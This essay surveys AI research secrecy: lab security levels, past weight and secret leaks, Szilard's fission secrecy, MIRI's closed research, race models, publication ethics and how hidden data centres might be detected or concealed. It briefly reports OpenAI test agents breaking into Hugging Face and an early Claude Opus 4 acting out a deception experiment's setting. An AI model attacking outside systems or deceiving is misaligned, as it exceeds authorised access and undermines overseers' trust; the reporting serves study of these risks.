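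The main defence is dividing research into compartments, so that few people know all of it. At the second security level, teams share sensitive work only with those who need it. At the third, the company keeps a formal list of who may enter each compartment and monitors what passes between compartments. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, so that even an employee planted by a foreign state should be able to reach only one. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and all work takes place in approved buildings. The company may also have to restrict travel and house researchers on site.

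These rules especially hinder AI research, where progress often comes from combining ideas from different areas. Someone who understands two sensitive projects might see how to improve both, but the fifth level bars anyone from knowing about both. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect staff to notice the restrictions at the third level, and the fourth and fifth to change how the whole organisation works.

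The experts mostly accepted that strong security is expensive and that stopping a state requires it. They disagreed about whether particular secrets were worth the cost. Only one of the twenty participants was listed as an expert in AI research, and most of the others worked in security, so the panel was better placed to judge how secrets leak than how much compartments would slow researchers down.

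Compartments also have to apply to software. A programming assistant that can read a company's entire codebase might show one team's secrets to another. At the fourth level a company has to ban assistants that run on outside servers, but an in-house assistant can still reveal secrets between teams unless the company limits what it can read.

A developer can protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at the fourth level and its ideas at the second because it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights. That would stop much of what a state might do to get a finished model, but it wouldn't stop two researchers from discussing the ideas at a conference.

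### What the laboratories have promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous models. Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that the company announced ASL-3, the third of its AI safety levels, for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The ASL-3 security measures aim mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. Anthropic described more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights, a restriction on which software staff computers can run, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. In a separate report on ASL-3, Anthropic conceded that its first version would almost certainly not be perfect.

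ASL-3 sounds like RAND's SL3 but covers fewer attackers. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy required model weights to be "highly protected" against theft by non-state attackers. Shortly before it activated ASL-3, the company revised the standard to exclude "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who already have access to the systems that process the weights or can request it. SL3 covers attacks by a senior researcher who turns against the company, so Anthropic could meet its own standard and still fall short of SL3.

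OpenAI tightened its security in August 2026, while preparing GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the level at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It promised better encryption and protection for the weights, isolated test environments, and restricted access to networks and tools. It also paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

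In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks while it improved its security. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted one of them on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating.

Most of these measures address misuse of the model or unauthorised actions by the model itself, though isolation also leaves a thief fewer ways to get data out. Neither announcement specifies which attackers the improved weight protection is meant to stop, so it's hard to place OpenAI on RAND's scale.

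Google DeepMind uses that scale. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends roughly SL2 for models that could substantially help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. It recommends SL3 for a model that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for one that could fully automate it. These recommendations are for the whole field. A thief who wants a capable model can take it from whichever laboratory protects it worst, so the recommendations are, as Google DeepMind notes, worth much less if other developers don't adopt them.

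Outsiders estimate that the laboratories' security is below the level the laboratories aim for. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops. A laboratory that allows this doesn't meet SL2, though the speaker expected the practice to become less common. *AI 2027*, a scenario of the near future published in April 2025, put its fictional leading company at about SL2. That is a guess by a few informed writers, and nobody has published an independent audit that would establish the actual level.

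### What has been lost so far

In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA models, the largest of which had 65 billion parameters. About a week later somebody posted the weights on a public forum, and Meta could not recall the copies. In January 2024 the head of Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of the company's older models. Citing these two leaks, RAND counts one known case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly.

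The leaks show how quickly weights spread once someone makes them public. They show little about how well a closed laboratory can defend itself, because in both cases the developer had chosen to give the weights to outsiders. Meta's loss was also temporary, since the company released a better model, Llama 2, for free in July 2023.

In early 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's latest technology, and took details of how it designed its systems. The *New York Times*, which reported the intrusion in July 2024, said the hacker hadn't reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI had told its staff and board but not the public, because the hacker had taken no customer data. It also hadn't told the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government. Outsiders still don't know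 which ideas the hacker took or whether anyone used them.

The best-documented theft is from Google. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with technology companies in China. The files described the chips in Google's data centres and the software that makes thousands of them work together on one large model. They contained no finished model, and much of the material was too detailed to sum up in a sentence, as some algorithmic insights can be. This kind of knowledge is part of the training recipe and the engineering behind it, and it would be useful to a follower with plenty of chips. There is no public evidence that any company used the files to build a better model.

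Anthropic had three smaller security incidents in 2026. In March it left a draft announcement of its Mythos model where outsiders could read it, which revealed the model's existence and how capable the company thought it was. Days later it accidentally published more than 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code. After Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, a group on the chat service Discord used it with the help of a contractor's access. As far as is publicly known, nobody obtained model weights in any of these incidents.

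Together, these cases cover all six kinds of secret in some form, but no publicly known case involves an outsider breaking into a leading laboratory and taking the weights of its best model. This is only weak evidence that the weights are safe, because a spy has good reason to keep such a theft quiet. The public learned of the LLaMA leak only because somebody posted the files. Stolen ideas are even harder to detect, since a company that uses one looks much like a company that had the same idea itself.

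### Which to protect first

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that algorithmic secrets needed protection more urgently than weights. While working on safety research at OpenAI, he warned its board after the forum intrusion that the company was doing too little to stop China from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, saying he had leaked other information, but he thinks his warnings played a part.

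Aschenbrenner thought developers were running out of new text to train on, and that their methods for overcoming this limit would decide who built AGI first. He expected these methods to help as much as a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger. Hundreds or thousands of employees knew important parts of the methods, and he believed the laboratories protected them hardly better than an ordinary start-up would. He thought model weights would become crucial later, once a model could do AI research itself, because a thief could then run as many copies as the available chips allowed. He wanted companies to start protecting both the methods and the weights at once, though the methods were already leaking and the weights worth stealing didn't yet exist.

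At the growth rates used in the earlier simple model of a lead, a secret worth a tenfold gain adds about ten months to the lead, as long as rivals don't find it themselves. Aschenbrenner's critics usually reply that rivals do find it. Reasoning models are a good test because they are the kind of advance he had in mind. They use reinforcement learning, which gives a model something to learn from besides human text. OpenAI released o1-preview three months after his essay, and within another four months DeepSeek had matched o1 and published its method. DeepSeek had been working on its training algorithm since before the essay appeared, and nobody has produced evidence that it stole OpenAI's method.

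The case weakens Aschenbrenner's argument less than it first seems to, because everyone learned from o1's release that the approach worked. In November 2023, journalists had reported a breakthrough in mathematical reasoning at OpenAI, reportedly an early stage of the same project. Counting from those reports, OpenAI was about fourteen months ahead of R1. Secrecy probably helped it most during the ten months before o1's release. So a laboratory may gain a lot by protecting an idea it uses only internally, but much less if customers can recognise the idea in the finished model.

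His argument also depends on who the thief is. A criminal group without the chips to use a training idea could still rent enough hardware to run stolen weights. LLaMA reached thousands of people who could never have trained it, whereas Google's files would have been useful to only a few organisations. The weights matter more if the main worry is that strangers will misuse a dangerous model, but ideas may matter as much or more if it is that a well-equipped rival will catch up.

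The second objection to guarding ideas is that compartments slow work, including work on safety. Researchers who look for dangerous behaviour in a model often need its weights and a detailed account of how its developer trained it. If only one small group has both, fewer people can notice a mistake, a problem that readers also raised about Yudkowsky's closed project. OpenAI reported that its new security requirements after the Hugging Face incident had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But those requirements isolate software that models run, and don't separate researchers from one another, so they don't show how much compartments would slow research.

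In practice the two sides disagree mainly about the highest levels of protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the first two levels of protection for ideas are close to normal good practice and impose little burden. Any company used to handling sensitive work can reach the third, which includes checks for unusual staff behaviour and on the copying of confidential files. These checks address losses like Google's. Someone who expects rivals to rediscover most ideas within months can still support all three levels, because they cost little compared with what a leading laboratory spends on research.

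The fourth and fifth levels are harder to justify for ideas, partly because of timing. Secure buildings and a system for vetting staff can take years to set up, while many insights lose their value within months. A company therefore has to accept the restrictions before it has made a discovery worth that much protection.

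## Withholding research to reduce risk

Security doesn't stop an idea from spreading if its owner publishes it. Companies mostly withhold ideas to protect their business, but some researchers have withheld results because they feared how others would use them.

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) introduced the usual term for this danger. It defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it. Bostrom classified these hazards partly by the kind of information that spreads. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details, because a capable reader can work them out. In this classification, model weights are closer to data and the attention mechanism is closer to an idea. An attention hazard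 arises when somebody singles out the powerful idea among many public ones, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-3 after publishing its scaling laws.

Bostrom also sorted hazards by the harm they lead to. Information that strengthens a particular opponent creates an enemy hazard, or a competitiveness hazard if the opponent is a business rival. New knowledge creates a development hazard when it leads to an ability that is dangerous whoever has it, perhaps because it makes severe accidents likely. A developer that fears an opponent can try to stay ahead, but this doesn't remove a development hazard and may bring the danger sooner.

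He illustrated this with a country that has much better weapons than its enemies. If it can keep only about one generation of weapons secret, faster research won't lengthen its lead, because its enemies will advance faster too. It should therefore advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. The same reasoning would apply to a leading AI laboratory if its ideas leak sooner as its lead grows.

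Bostrom thought the best response to an information hazard was often to ignore it, because the benefits of knowledge are so large. Clumsy suppression can also reveal to an adversary which idea is valuable. He quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who warned that people with access to secrets gain status from them and so have a reason to exaggerate the danger of publishing. Where restraint makes sense, researchers can also do less of the dangerous work, which leaves them with no secret to protect.

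### Szilard and the chain reaction

People who favour withholding AI research often cite Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists found the idea of secrecy alien and suspected that he wanted to make money from his patents.

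The danger became much more concrete when physicists learned in January 1939 that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split releases enough new neutrons to split further nuclei, the reaction can sustain itself. Szilard, by then in New York, wanted to keep research on these neutrons secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

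On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was working on the same problem, that he might later send a cable asking for secrecy. In March, Szilard and Fermi each confirmed that fission releases neutrons. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, from the US Department of Energy's history of the atomic bomb, quotes Szilard's later recollection that on the night of his experiment he had little doubt "the world was headed for grief". Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication if most of his colleagues wanted to, and the Columbia physicists asked their journal to hold their papers.

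The French then published their own finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had published how many neutrons each split releases, which would largely decide whether a chain reaction was possible. He and his friends proposed that physicists keep submitting papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support.

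Joliot-Curie called the proposal "very reasonable" but said it came too late. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his team feared that others would publish first and leave the French struggling to raise money for nuclear power research. They also doubted that anyone could keep private copies from reaching Germany. The request seemed to come from two refugees of little standing, since neither Fermi nor any leading American had written in support. Szilard's promised cable took weeks to arrive, and an American news service meanwhile wrongly reported that a team in Washington had already announced the same result.

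On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments. Weart thinks Szilard came very close to succeeding, which seems generous, because the plan needed every capable group to agree and the French had already published part of the secret. But some of the reasons the French had for refusing were avoidable, and a letter from Fermi might at least have made the plan look serious.

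Scientists in the warring countries stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, but American physicists continued for longer. Their government left the decision to them, and Szilard suggested paying young physicists to make up for the publications they would lose. In 1940 a senior colleague persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Another physicist held back a paper predicting that reactors could make the element later named plutonium. In June, two researchers at Berkeley published the first step towards plutonium without noticing its connection to a bomb.

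The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, to organise proper censorship. Editors sent papers on fission to his committee, which approved harmless ones for publication and circulated the rest privately. He promised the authors he would eventually publish their work with its original date. Within weeks the physicists were censoring all American fission research themselves.

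The carbon result may have been their most valuable secret. German scientists had wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. Publishing the result might have corrected them, though Germany also never put anything like America's resources into building a bomb. The secret lasted partly because the Germans thought they already knew the answer. Something similar could have happened in AI if DeepMind had kept Chinchilla secret, because other developers were following OpenAI's mistaken advice and had little reason to check it.

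Withholding fission research also hinted at the American bomb project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it.

Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed mostly because the German advance had changed people's minds. One leading physicist told Breit that he would have opposed such censorship six months earlier. Breit's task was also easier because nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal. AI researchers can post a paper online the day they finish it, so asking a few editors to withhold papers would achieve much less.

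### MIRI's closed research

In November 2018 MIRI announced that its research would become "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called MIRI the first prominent organisation in the field to stop publishing all its findings. Jack Clark of OpenAI said the experiment would at least show other researchers what such a step leads to.

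MIRI's policy of withholding research mainly covered a search for new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and control than deep learning. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, feared that insights into alignment might also make AI more capable. He thought they might resemble interval arithmetic, a way of keeping track of rounding errors that makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, in which case MIRI could safely publish them. But they might instead resemble probability theory, which doesn't classify photographs by itself but helped researchers invent the methods that do. Soares didn't think anyone could tell in advance which kind MIRI would find.

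Soares also thought researchers worked better in private. Some had been avoiding ideas they might regret publishing, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. The policy let them develop ideas first and consider publication later. It would also save MIRI the time it spent explaining half-finished work that few outsiders found useful. Soares compared that work to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which few people needed to read once James Clerk Maxwell had condensed the ideas into equations.

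The last reason somewhat weakens the first, because publishing an early result probably does little harm if almost nobody can use it. But Soares worried about what others might build from it over five or ten years, and both reasons can hold on that timescale. He acknowledged that the danger would be smaller if AGI was close, because MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence how anyone built it.

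MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. Recruiting would be harder because outsiders could no longer try working with MIRI on the new projects. Other researchers would learn less from MIRI and have less of its work to comment on, and donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support. Keeping the secrets would also take time and strain social relations.

Some of this secrecy applied between colleagues. In 2021 a former researcher criticised a rule that staff shouldn't ask one another what they were working on. By this account, the rule mainly concealed who was on a secret project, and an outsider who knew that would learn almost nothing about AI. Staff could instead have said that they were on such a project without naming it. The former researcher suspected that the rule served to isolate people. Others replied that government and military researchers follow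 stricter rules, and that some people would rather say nothing than work out exactly what they may say. Those replies show that people can work under such rules, but not that the rules suited a small group looking for basic concepts, where a chance conversation may be worth more than in a large engineering project.

According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares reported in December 2020 that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue it as their main work. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, one employee still thought an ambitious research push, which the employee dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet, although it produced "(essentially) nothing".

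MIRI's research might have failed even if it had been done in public, since researchers often fail to find new foundations for a field. But secrecy probably made the failure less useful, because outsiders couldn't suggest corrections or learn which approaches to avoid. There is also no public evidence that the policy kept a dangerous capability from spreading. Soares had given up a sure benefit to avoid an uncertain harm, and the research didn't produce the breakthrough that would have justified doing so.

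MIRI then became more open about its views. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its main priorities because it had lost hope that alignment research would succeed in time and had found the public more receptive than it expected. It now wanted governments to stop progress towards AI smarter than people.

### A race with and without information

A developer can hide its progress as well as its methods. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a mathematical model to examine whether hiding progress makes a race safer.

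In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The larger μ is, the more the result depends on capability. If μ is 2, for instance, the largest possible gap in capability is twice what a team can add to its score by dropping all its precautions.

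A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. When the gain and the cost are equal, no team can do better by changing its own choice (a Nash equilibrium), and

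$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

The teams choose complete safety if this formula gives 1 or more. They are more careful when skill matters more, and less careful when there are more teams or the teams dislike one another more.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses

$$s(x)=\frac{x}{en-e+1}$$

so weak teams gamble the most. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the best team wins and only has to be safe enough to stay ahead of the second best. When the gap between them is Δ, the winner chooses s = Δ/e. In both cases complete safety is again the upper limit. Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might give the teams produces these probabilities of disaster:

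| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Range of skill (μ) | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that risk was lowest, in every case they compared, when teams knew nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners on safety, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind.

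No laboratory can choose total ignorance, though. "Racing to the Precipice" described AI research in 2013 as close to that state, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today developers test their own models constantly and can compare them with their rivals' products. A laboratory that hides its results can at most move the race from the last column of the table to the one before it. With two bitter rivals and μ at 2, this reduces the risk from 42% to 33%. With milder rivals and less variation in skill, it raises the risk from 42% to 56%, because a team that would have known it was safely ahead now skimps on safety in case it isn't.

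These results depend on strong assumptions. One is that the first team to finish wins everything, but rivals have usually matched a new AI model within months. Others are that every precaution slows a team down, that no team can promise to wait or inspect another's work, and that teams make no systematic mistakes about one another. In reality, secrecy can make people overestimate a rival. Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared that Hitler might get the bomb first, and they later learned that Germany hadn't been close.

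The model by Armstrong and colleagues covers only knowledge of how capable the teams are. It doesn't include the spread of technical knowledge, so it can't show whether publishing an algorithm is safe. They also suggest that sharing technology could reduce enmity, and less enmity always lowers the risk in their model. They admit that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

### When withholding buys time

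In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. They didn't count other benefits of publication, such as economic growth, so their answer alone can't settle whether to publish.

Publication makes the most difference to people who can use a result but couldn't have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". It depends on what is published, since an original insight mainly helps strong research groups that were close to finding it, while code and weights help weaker ones.

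Defenders benefit from the publication of a weakness if they didn't already know about it and can repair it. Software companies can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user automatically, so there are good reasons to publish software flaws after a short delay. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

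Shevlane and Dafoe thought misuse of AI often resembled the case of the locks, where the weakness is hard to fix. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and a software update can't easily change that habit. A detector might help, but it could require someone to monitor private calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases. Their argument is weaker for hacking, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws if they get it early enough.

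Shevlane and Dafoe also think researchers should ignore the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This addresses a real problem, because a hundred groups could each publish on the grounds that the other ninety-nine will. But a researcher who follows the rule alone can lose the credit for a discovery without slowing anyone down, as Joliot-Curie feared. The rule is more useful as a reason to seek an agreement than for predicting what one person's silence will achieve.

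The simple model of a lead gives a rough estimate of how long withholding research delays others. At the growth rates used earlier, withholding an idea that makes the same compute 1.2 times as effective delays them by about 25 days, and withholding one that makes it ten times as effective delays them by about ten months. These are maximum delays, because somebody else may find the idea sooner.

Suppose a researcher withholds an idea that gives a tenfold improvement, and another group publishes it a year later. An ability that the idea would have made possible immediately arrives about ten months late. An ability that would have become possible after nine months arrives only three months late, since everyone has the idea by the twelfth month. Abilities more than a year away aren't delayed at all. Withholding an idea therefore postpones AGI only if the secret lasts until AGI is near, or if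 it delays other ideas that the first would have led to.

A single researcher can reduce risk by withholding an idea if the idea is a major one, few others are close to it, and defenders don't need it. Most papers don't meet these conditions. Cottier estimates that even the lessons of GPT-3 might have stayed secret for only about six months, and a delay of a few months is useful mainly to people who have a plan for using the time.

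### Making research illegal

A law against publishing could in principle remove the excuse that others will publish anyway. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide halt to the development of superhuman AI. They want governments to put large collections of AI chips under international supervision and ban further publication of research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques. They cite the transformer paper as an example of a single publication that changed what the same chips could do.

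In November 2025 Aaron Scher and his colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Training GPT-3 would have been legal, but training Kimi K2.5 took almost six times the limit. The treaty would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or training more efficient.

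The research ban exists because better algorithms gradually make a limit on compute less effective. If a dangerous ability needs 10²⁶ operations with today's methods, developers limited to 10²⁴ would reach it in 4.2 years with methods improving threefold a year, and in just over one year at Scher's highest estimate of 60-fold. Both rates come from a period when researchers had more chips every year. Progress would probably slow under the treaty because researchers need chips to test ideas. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the largest gains appear only at large scale, which suggests that small experiments would miss some of them.

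Governments can count chips more easily than they can check what people are thinking about. A treaty banning AI research would have to separate it from statistics, chip design and ordinary software engineering, and officials would have to explain what was banned without drawing attention to the most promising ideas. Inspectors could interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, but a small group could still work on theory unnoticed. The treaty could therefore more plausibly stop companies from developing and testing ideas at scale than prevent people from having them.

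American law already treats much information about nuclear weapons as secret, even if a private citizen works it out independently. In 1979 the government used this law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge blocked the article in March, but the government dropped the case in September after a newspaper printed similar information, and the article came out in November.

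Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal also depends on their belief that superhuman AI would very probably kill everyone. Someone who thinks the danger is real but moderate would have to weigh that danger against lost medical and scientific progress, limits on free speech, and the power such a law gives the officials who enforce it. Kantrowitz's warning about people who benefit from secrecy also applies to those officials.

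### Safety papers and open models

Researchers also disagree about publishing safety work, especially interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a neural network. Soares supports this research but warned in 2023 that if it goes well, it may also show people how to build more capable systems, and that researchers should be ready to stop sharing it widely. Anthropic's work on "induction heads", parts of a transformer that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, is a small example. In 2022 Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used a test of this skill to help design H3, an alternative to the transformer. Developers have largely kept the transformer, so any harm seems slight.

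The case for publishing interpretability research is that it helps outsiders check a company's claims, and that a safety method protects people only where developers use it. If a laboratory keeps a reliable test for deception secret, other laboratories can't use it to check their models. However, companies can have commercial reasons to withhold research as well as safety reasons. In 2025 Amodei called for much more interpretability research across the field, but also said Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from it.

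Another concern is that AI models learn from published safety research. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes behaved as if it were in the fictional setting of one of the company's earlier experiments on deception. Transcripts from that experiment were in its training data. The same year Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that training on many texts about treacherous AI might make models more likely to behave that way. Researchers can reduce this risk without hiding anything from people by putting a recognisable string of characters in a document so that developers know to leave it out of the training data. This relies on every developer checking for the string.

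Advocates of open models think proponents of secrecy often assume that attackers would have nothing to work with if a model weren't published. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that the relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They reviewed studies of several kinds of misuse and found that most hadn't measured this. They acknowledged that once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it or see how they use it. Their test resembles Shevlane and Dafoe's question about what attackers could obtain anyway, but they put more of the burden of proof on those who want to restrict access.

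Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in July 2024 that foreign states would steal closed models anyway, so secrecy would mostly disadvantage American companies and universities. That may be right about the most capable states, but it hardly applies to criminals who can download a free model and couldn't have stolen one. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced as AI approached superhuman ability.

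Developers can also release a model but withhold dangerous knowledge from it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The model knew much less about the subject but did almost as well on others. It also resisted attempts to teach it the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of further training. The method doesn't help if somebody supplies the missing information along with a question. It would also be hard to use against hacking, because a model that programs well has learned much of what a hacker needs.

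## Whether a whole project can still be hidden

A laboratory can hide part of its work by withholding a paper. To hide the whole project, it must conceal either that the project exists or how capable its systems have become. By 2026 no leading company could plausibly have hidden its existence, but several had models that the public knew little about.

### What outsiders can see

A frontier project needs a great deal of power, many chips and very large buildings, and Epoch AI tracks data centres by looking for these things. AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually has to stand on the roof or beside the building. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts recognise an AI data centre in a satellite picture by this equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American operators normally need a permit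 to install them. The permit applications often give the owner, the address and the number of buildings planned.

The analysts can also estimate what is inside. They count and measure the cooling units and fans, then compare them with the specifications of hundreds of products. A Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and from these they estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit gave almost exactly the same figure. From the power, they work out roughly how many chips the building can hold. The method can go wrong. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one type of cooling unit for another and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts.

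Building a data centre in a remote place does little to hide it from satellites. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI data centers* that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the AI computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. SemiAnalysis also sells its own tracking of data centres to private customers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

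Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30 to 78%. The rest isn't all hidden, because the database mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. But Epoch AI says it can miss data centres below about 100 megawatts.

A company also has to attract staff and investors. Researchers want to know who they would be working for, and few people will put billions of dollars into a business that can't show them customers. But a state can order people to work in secret and can pay for the chips out of a military budget.

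### What a state might still conceal

Epoch AI's formulas give a rough idea of how small a hidden site could be. Its speculative figure for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. If the chips achieve a fifth of that speed and run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the developer needs

$$\frac{6.6\times 10^{25}}{0.2\times 1.98\times 10^{15}\times 8.64\times 10^{6}}\approx 19{,}300\ \text{chips}$$

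Each chip draws 700 watts. The rest of the servers and the network multiply that by 1.74, and cooling and other losses multiply it by a further 1.4, so the site needs about 33 megawatts. That is a third of the size at which Epoch AI becomes confident of noticing a site. At Epoch AI's usual figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, the site would cost around $900 million.

That covers only the final training run of a model from 2025. Experiments, failed runs and use of the finished model all take additional computing. The leaders also now work at a larger scale, since the record for power in a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A state could probably hide a project a year or two behind the leaders, but would find it much harder to hide one that kept up with them.

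A secret project could make detection harder in several ways. Chinese operators often put substations inside buildings, and many governments don't publish permits. Amazon has a standard building that holds tens of thousands of chips and has no obvious cooling fans outside. The simplest method is to rent a publicly known data centre, because Epoch AI often can't tell who is renting one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Chinese developers had rented restricted chips through data centres in other countries, a loophole that the US Commerce Department addressed with an interim rule on 16 November.

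Intelligence agencies have better satellite images than Epoch AI can buy, as well as spies and intercepted messages. A state might therefore hide a project from the public but not from its main rivals. A sudden stop in publication can also be a clue, as it was for Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that papers on fission had stopped appearing.

### Models the public didn't know about

Satellite images can't show whether a cluster is serving customers or running an unreleased model. When a company releases a model, outsiders can test it, read its documentation and complain about it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal deployment generates no such signals.

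The public first heard of Anthropic's Mythos, one of the strongest models of 2026, through the draft announcement left exposed in March, before the restricted release of Mythos Preview in April. Published assessments also went out of date quickly. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a risk report Anthropic issued in February, notes that neither document applies to Mythos Preview, because both consider only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

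In July the public learned about an unreleased OpenAI model because it had helped attack Hugging Face. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that OpenAI has still not named all the models involved. It has said only that they included GPT-5.6 and an "even more capable pre-release model". OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. If the unnamed model was an early version of Astra, OpenAI was running it more than seven weeks before customers could use it.

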